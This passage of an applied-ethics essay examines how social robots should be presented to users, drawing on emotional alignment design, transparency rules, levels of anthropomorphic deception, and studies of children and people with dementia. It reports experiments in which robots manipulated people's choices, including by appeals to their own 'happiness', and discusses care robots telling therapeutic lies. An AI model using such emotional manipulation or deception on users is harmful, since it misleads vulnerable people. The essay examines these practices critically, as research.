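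The objector should also count only the false beliefs that a less burdensome measure would not have prevented. Suppose denial spares 30 owners, but a clear explanation of how the robot works would have spared 25 of them without anyone giving up the practice. Denial then gets credit for only five owners and 25 bad days, so it fails again.

The value of the practice is just as uncertain. Someone who thinks that thanking a robot does nobody any good could set the benefit at zero, and then preventing a single false belief would be enough to justify denial. This view is not unreasonable, since there is little evidence that courtesy to robots improves how people treat one another. But the benefit should also include whatever owners get out of the practice, and the woman who is fond of her robot would presumably miss saying good night to it.

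In this example, the chance that the robots have minds is too low to affect the result much. If it were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm from wronging them would be 100 bad days instead of 1, and denial would have to spare more than 40 owners to do more good than harm. The expected harm is also only an average. If all the robots are the same model, probably either all of them have minds or none does, so the actual harm would be either nothing or 100,000 bad days.

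Very little of that harm would come from people not thanking robots. If a robot could feel, a much greater danger would be owners who had learned that kicking it doesn't matter.

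## How should robots in use be presented to the people who meet them?

A clear explanation of how a robot works may prevent many of the false beliefs that denying it moral consideration is supposed to prevent, and it lets people go on treating the robot politely. But people also form their ideas of what a robot is from its face and voice, its advertising, and the way others talk about it. Rules for presenting robots therefore have to cover their design as well as what is said about them.

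### Reactions that fit the machine

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel watched Honda's Asimo dance and kick footballs at Disneyland. By the end of the show he thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it in the head, though he might have enjoyed shooting his laptop. A machine's surface features can provoke reactions that have nothing to do with its moral status, which Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) call the ASIMO Problem in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*.

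They propose that designers should generally avoid making machines that deserve no moral consideration but that ordinary users want to give a lot of it. If engineers ever build a machine that does deserve consideration, they should make it look and sound as though it does. They worry about a passenger who sees the robot Asimo and a stranger fall overboard. Asimo calls out that it is dying, and the passenger saves it while the stranger drowns.

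This sets a high threshold. Schwitzgebel and Garza think stuffed animals and Japanese helper robots for the elderly probably comply with the rule, because they doubt that normal people would sacrifice substantial human interests for such objects out of a false belief. By that standard, a manufacturer could keep selling a robotic seal unchanged.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose a later, stricter version of the rule in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, which says that a machine should draw emotional reactions that suit its capacities and moral status. People "overshoot" when they respond to a machine as if it mattered more than it does, and "undershoot" when they respond as if it mattered less. They can also have the wrong kind of reaction, as they would if a sentient machine screamed when it was happy.

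For a robot with no feelings, only overshooting is possible. A company following the policy would replace a pleading low-battery voice with a beep and delete "I missed you" from the script. If a future robot could suffer, the same policy would forbid the company from hiding it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a sentient system in a bland box that wants to live but can only display a message asking the user to confirm deletion. Many users would press "Y", even if they had been told that the box was a person.

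Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception to the policy for fiction and role-play, so people may still play along with a robot. They say it can be healthy to mourn an AI companion as one might mourn a character in a film, but ordinary attitudes should return when the fiction ends. A parent who pays for a chatbot's luxury features and then can't afford emergency dental care for a child has carried the fiction too far.

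By this test, the woman who thanks her robot every night is doing nothing wrong if she would still sell it to pay the dentist. Pretending is harder to stop with a robot than with a film, though, because the robot stays in the hallway. Saying good night as she switches it off may help by marking the end of the game, so that she can treat the robot as an appliance for the rest of the evening.

### Machines whose status is unclear

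*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks and remedies, points out that emotional alignment requires designers to know roughly what a machine's moral status is. This is a small problem for a robotic seal, but it would be a serious one for a robot whose moral status experts disagreed about.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that the design should then reflect the disagreement. A talking system could explain why its moral status is uncertain, and designers could add faces and voices only as a system became more likely to matter. They want users to be appropriately unsure whether the machine matters, rather than to conclude that it matters a moderate amount. A written answer can express that uncertainty, but it is hard to imagine a face that conveys a one-in-ten chance of sentience, and most people would simply respond to the face.

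Schwitzgebel and Garza's other rule, the "Excluded Middle Policy", would avoid this difficulty. Under it, developers who can build machines of reasonably disputable status should consider making only machines whose status is clear one way or the other. People would then not have to choose between wrongly excluding a disputable machine and wrongly including it. Schwitzgebel and Garza read Bryson's proposal to build only robots simple enough to own as a version of this policy.

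The policy would leave today's robotic seals on the market. But if a company's prototype had learned to protect itself from damage in ways that experts disagreed about, the company would have to simplify the robot or not release it.

But the policy needs a threshold for "clear". Schwitzgebel and Garza say that serious views about consciousness range from the theory that everything has it to the theory that only mature humans do, and only in their more reflective moments. If one dissenting theory were enough to make a machine's status unclear, the policy would forbid building even a toaster. To make the rule workable, its writers would have to specify how much expert doubt counts and who measures it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that the policy is an ideal, and that developers may have no clean way to go directly from machines that plainly lack consciousness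 to machines that plainly have it.

### Transparency and disclosure

The transparency rule that Margaret Boden and colleagues proposed is simpler. It is the fourth of the principles of robotics they drew up in 2010, which were published by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funding body. The rule calls for transparency and rules out making robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users.

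Schwitzgebel and Garza say that this is half of their own rule. It guards against people overestimating a robot's mind, but it does not protect a sentient machine housed in a dull box. It also leaves "transparent" undefined. A manufacturer might print a warning in the manual, have the robot introduce itself as a machine, or leave its joints and charging socket in view. The manual is the weakest of these, because a visitor or a grandchild is unlikely to open it.

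A robot can also be transparent without being emotionally aligned. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a machine with an expressive face and voice that wears a label reading "I am not sentient". A user may believe the label and still feel that the machine is sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sebo consider this design flawed in at least one respect, though it may be acceptable overall, particularly if people treat the machine as a character. Flattery's principle, that robots should look as little as possible like beings that can feel, would rule out the expressive face.

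Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that information is enough. They ask whether people can give informed consent to interacting with a social robot if they cannot help responding to it. They cite experiments in which robots got people to pour orange juice over a plant or take a wrong turn during an evacuation. In another experiment, a robot that adapted its script to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30 percent longer.

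These experiments are evidence about how robots influence what people do. A participant can pour juice on a plant because a robot told her to without believing that the robot has feelings, just as a driver can follow wrong directions from a satnav. Disclosure therefore looks more promising for correcting false beliefs, as in the experiments with George, than for protecting people from manipulation.

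The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with both problems, but separately. According to *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026), Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and Article 50 requires clear disclosure when people interact with AI. The paper applies both articles to robots as well as chatbots. They apparently cover only products that use AI, with or without a body, so a toy cat that purrs when stroking it triggers a simple switch might fall outside them.

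On this description, Article 50 requires a company to reveal that its product is AI, but not that it lacks feelings. A robot could introduce itself as an AI system and then tell its owner that it had missed her. Anyone challenging the second remark in law would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulation and show that the remark distorted her behaviour.

### Four levels of pretence

Babel and colleagues, who study how people interact with robots and AI, want designers to decide how much pretence a product needs. They sort systems by three things that a system's appearance, words and behaviour may suggest: likeness to a human, agency (acting on goals of its own) and selfhood (which includes emotions and a lasting identity). Their framework has four levels, each adding to the one before. In the table, we apply the levels to a robot vacuum cleaner. "I love to vacuum!" is Babel and colleagues'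 example, and we invented the other lines.

| Level | What the system claims | What the vacuum cleaner might say |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | Nothing; a light shows that it has finished |
| 1 | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "Cleaning finished. Remember, this is just a robot." |
| 2 | Human likeness and agency | "I'm going to do the kitchen next." |
| 3 | Human likeness, agency and selfhood | "I love to vacuum!" |

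Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be standard for most products and Level 2 should require a strong reason, such as helping someone to exercise or learn. They would allow Level 3 only in rare cases where it is absolutely necessary, such as a system that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die" while waiting for a human to take over. At every level, they want users or their guardians to give consent in a conversation that covers examples and risks.

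In one experiment that Babel and colleagues describe, a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. Sometimes it cited the count from "my computer vision system", and sometimes it said that using its guess would make it happy. The appeal to happiness worked significantly better. A company that wants to sell service plans therefore has a motive to write Level 3 lines, which a reviewer can find by applying the framework to the script line by line.

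However, the levels measure what a system claims, and people may believe much more or much less. One owner can pity a silent vacuum cleaner at Level 0, and another can laugh at "I love to vacuum!" without believing it. Babel and colleagues also say that the talking vacuum cleaner could return to Level 1 by adding that it was just kidding and that robots can't really love things. This is doubtful, because a machine that says it was kidding seems to have a sense of humour.

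The framework also fits animal robots badly. A robotic seal never says "I", but Babel and colleagues hold that even a speechless machine claims human likeness if its movements communicate emotions. A seal that wriggles with apparent pleasure when stroked seems to claim an emotion, which would put it at Level 3 alongside chatbots that say they love their users. A reviewer who counts only words would put it at Level 0, and neither rating helps a care home decide whether to buy the seal.

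### Young children

Adults can usually drop the pretence that a robot has feelings when something important depends on it. Young children may not be able to, and they don't choose the robots they are given. Berzuk and colleagues note that children have treated robots as friends and told them secrets they would not tell an adult.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that the state should perhaps let companies sell emotionally misaligned AI to adults if they label it clearly, but ban its sale to children. Yet Schwitzgebel and Garza earlier proposed a partial exception for children's toys. Attachment to a toy might help a child develop moral feelings, which the child could keep after learning that the toy does not warrant serious concern. This resembles Elder's view of courtesy as practice, and it depends on the same unproven claim that the practice carries over to people.

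The two suggestions are compatible if the exception covers only toys that leave most of the pretending to the child. It would then cover teddy bears but not a robot that says it will be sad if the child stops playing. A law would need to specify this difference, because a ban on everything that makes children overestimate a toy's feelings could cover teddy bears too.

Babel and colleagues allow that a reading tutor for children might work at Level 2 and say things like "I learn so much when you read to me!" They call this a "Santa Claus AI" and recognise that somebody will have to decide when and how to tell the child the truth. With this line, the tutor could avoid the problem by saying "You read that whole page without stopping!" instead, which is just as encouraging and is true. Designers should at least have to show that the false version teaches children better before they use it.

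Some robots are used in therapy for children. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a study in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than he did in class and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The researchers also warned that a child might become permanently attached to a robot or prefer it to people. One short session can't establish either the benefit or the danger. But a therapist who wants the boy to use his new skills with people has a good reason to tell him from the first day that NAO is a machine for practising with.

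### People with dementia

A child will probably learn in time what a robot is, but someone with dementia may understand this and later forget it. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed research on how people with dementia perceive robots. They searched six databases for work from the previous ten years and kept 26 of the 991 papers they found. These studies included 558 people with dementia and 21 robots, most of them animal-like.

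Many participants treated the robots as living things. They asked about feeding a robotic cat or letting it out, and one woman with severe dementia seemed to check a crying baby robot for a wet nappy. Some became distressed because they couldn't tell what a meowing robotic cat wanted. When staff took a robotic dog away to clean it and change its battery, one resident screamed and went looking for it.

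But participants' views also shifted, sometimes within a single remark. One said that a robotic cat had two broken legs, then added, "Good job it's not real!" Another told the robotic seal Paro that he loved it, then scratched its tummy and said that its batteries were there and it wasn't dead yet. Wang and colleagues conclude that such responses do not necessarily show that someone holds a false belief, since people without dementia talk to robots in similar ways.

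They explain the difference with a theory that distinguishes fast, automatic impressions from slower reflection. Anyone may have the quick impression that a purring cat is content. Most people can correct it by reflecting, but someone with dementia may be unable to, and then the impression becomes a belief. Wang and colleagues think the problem arises when people suspend disbelief without realizing it. A resident could therefore say the same words to the seal in play one day and out of a false belief the next.

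Only seven of the 26 studies in the review described how the robot was introduced. Four introduced it plainly as a robot, one treated it like a human baby, and two were neutral or mixed. Of the 13 studies that reported how staff, relatives or researchers talked about the robot during sessions, eight included neutral or truthful explanations and five included remarks that kept up the illusion. None reported telling participants afterwards what the robot was.

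Telling people that a robot is a robot doesn't always prevent false beliefs about it. In one hospital study, a staff member told a patient called Max that Paro was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. Someone also told him, "I think it [PARO] likes you," and Max later cheered because he had decided that it did. In another study, caregivers introduced a robotic cat as a robot, but one participant, influenced by its purring and breathing, still took it for a real cat on some days.

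We can't tell from these cases how much the introduction matters, because nobody compared different introductions under controlled conditions. Wang and colleagues also say there isn't enough evidence to determine which design features mislead people. In one study, the people running the sessions introduced a robot called Sanne seven times as a floor cleaner, six times as a cat and five times simply as "it". Researchers could build on this by assigning such introductions at random and recording what residents say and do afterwards, to learn whether the words make a difference.

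The benefits are uncertain too. Most of the studies reported better moods or less loneliness, but only nine measured changes quantitatively, and several of those changes were not statistically significant. No one has shown that the benefits depend on residents believing the robot is alive.

Until there is better evidence, Wang and colleagues advise staff to notice how clearly a resident is thinking that day and to introduce the robot in simple terms that hint at how it works, such as by mentioning the sensors in its whiskers. They say that if a resident forms a false belief, staff may follow her lead but should not add to it.

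### White lies by care robots

Human carers sometimes go further and lie. For example, when a woman with dementia asks where her mother is, a carer who knows that the mother died years ago may say she will come tomorrow. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) discusses whether robots should tell such lies. The paper is a short discussion of earlier research and reaches no firm conclusion.

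Cox and colleagues report that carers usually try to keep people in the early stages of dementia in touch with reality, by mentioning the date or the names of relatives. In the later stages this can cause distress, and some carers then turn to "therapeutic lies", told for the person's benefit. A robot that did the same would have to judge how confused the person was and whether the truth would hurt them. It would also need new lies, since an old one may stop working. Cox and colleagues add that carers sometimes deceive people because they are short of time or staff, which is much harder to justify.

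A robot's lie to a resident about her dead mother differs from a robot seal's lifelike cry because it concerns the world outside the robot. A robot could tell such a lie while being open about having no feelings, so the rules about machine nature wouldn't prevent it. It seems safer to leave decisions about whether to tell such lies to a carer who knows the resident and can answer to her family.

Some lies are also unnecessary. Babel and colleagues think it might be permissible in extreme cases for a robot to tell a patient that it will be very upset if she doesn't take her medication. The robot could instead play a recording of the patient's daughter, who really would be upset, asking her to take it.

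Cox and colleagues cite research by Koh and colleagues on robot pets in nursing homes. People there worried at first that residents would think the pets were real, but most became comfortable with the robots after seeing them in use. Their growing comfort may mean that the residents were happier than expected, or merely that the people around them had got used to the deception.

### A robot seal in a care home

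Suppose a care home buys a robotic seal and calls it Snowy. Joan, who has moderate dementia and used to keep cats, is fond of it. Arthur, who has no dementia, thinks it is silly. Joan's son Peter visits on Sundays. The home could present the seal in any of the three ways in the table. The wording is invented, and the last column assumes that staff can adjust what the seal does.

| Presented as | What staff tell residents | What staff tell families | How the seal behaves |
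|---|---|---|---|
| An animal | "This is Snowy. He's been waiting for you." | Some residents think he is alive, so please play along. | It coos and blinks all day, and staff charge it out of sight. |
| A device | "This is a robot. Sensors make it move when you stroke it." | It is equipment for calming residents and has no feelings. | It moves only when someone touches it, and its switch is visible. |
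| An openly artificial companion | "This is Snowy, our robot seal. We say hello, and good night when we switch him off." | It is a machine without feelings. Greeting it is a custom here, and nobody has to join in. | It coos and blinks during sessions, then charges in the lounge where everyone can see it. |

Presenting the seal as an animal raises the most objections. It breaks the EPSRC principle, and Sparrow would say that it wrongs Joan, because the staff hope she will mistake a robot for a real pet. It could also make her unhappy. If she thinks Snowy is alive, she may save her dinner for him or lie awake because nobody has fed him. Sooner or later Arthur will say that it's a toy, and she may feel humiliated. Peter may decide that she has company and come less often, as the Sharkeys fear.

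The staff might reply that Joan is calmer when she thinks the seal is real. If she is very distressed one evening and nothing else helps, that could justify letting her believe it. But it is a poor reason to tell every resident that the seal is real, since many of them could have enjoyed it knowing it was a robot.

Presenting the seal as a device is honest and would satisfy most of the rules. But a furry object with large eyes still looks like an animal, so Joan may take it for one whatever the staff say. Correcting her each time she calls it "darling" will embarrass her over a harmless word. The residents would also lose whatever they get from greeting the seal together, which Elder would regret.

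The third presentation tries to keep the custom and stay honest. The charger in the lounge serves partly the same purpose as Xunzi's untuned zither, since everyone can see that Snowy needs electricity and not fish. The home can also choose courtesies that are useful whatever the seal is, such as having staff ask Joan before lifting it off her lap, which is polite to her.

The charge in premise 1, that considerate treatment encourages belief in the robot's mind, can still be made against this option. Joan may hear the nurses say good night to Snowy and conclude that he can hear them. She would then be like the farmers at the rain sacrifice, taking part in a ceremony that others understand differently. Staff who talk about Snowy all day may also slip into saying that he likes her. They could agree to describe only what the seal does and what the residents feel, with phrases such as "It moves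 when you stroke it" or "You look happy with him".

Joan should have some say in this. On a day when she is thinking clearly, staff could show her the seal with its switch and charger, and ask what she would want them to say if she later came to think it was alive. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers and carers usually answer such questions for people with dementia, although many people with mild dementia can still speak for themselves. Peter could tell the staff what he thinks she would have wanted, but he may also be thinking of his own comfort.

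Suppose Joan asks one evening whether Snowy is hungry. Staff who present him as an animal have to say they will feed him later, and she may ask to watch. Staff who present him as a device can say machines don't eat, which is true but a little abrupt. Under the third approach, a nurse can say, "He's a robot, so he never gets hungry, and we've charged his battery." If Joan still worries, the nurse can promise that somebody will look after him overnight, and then plug him in.
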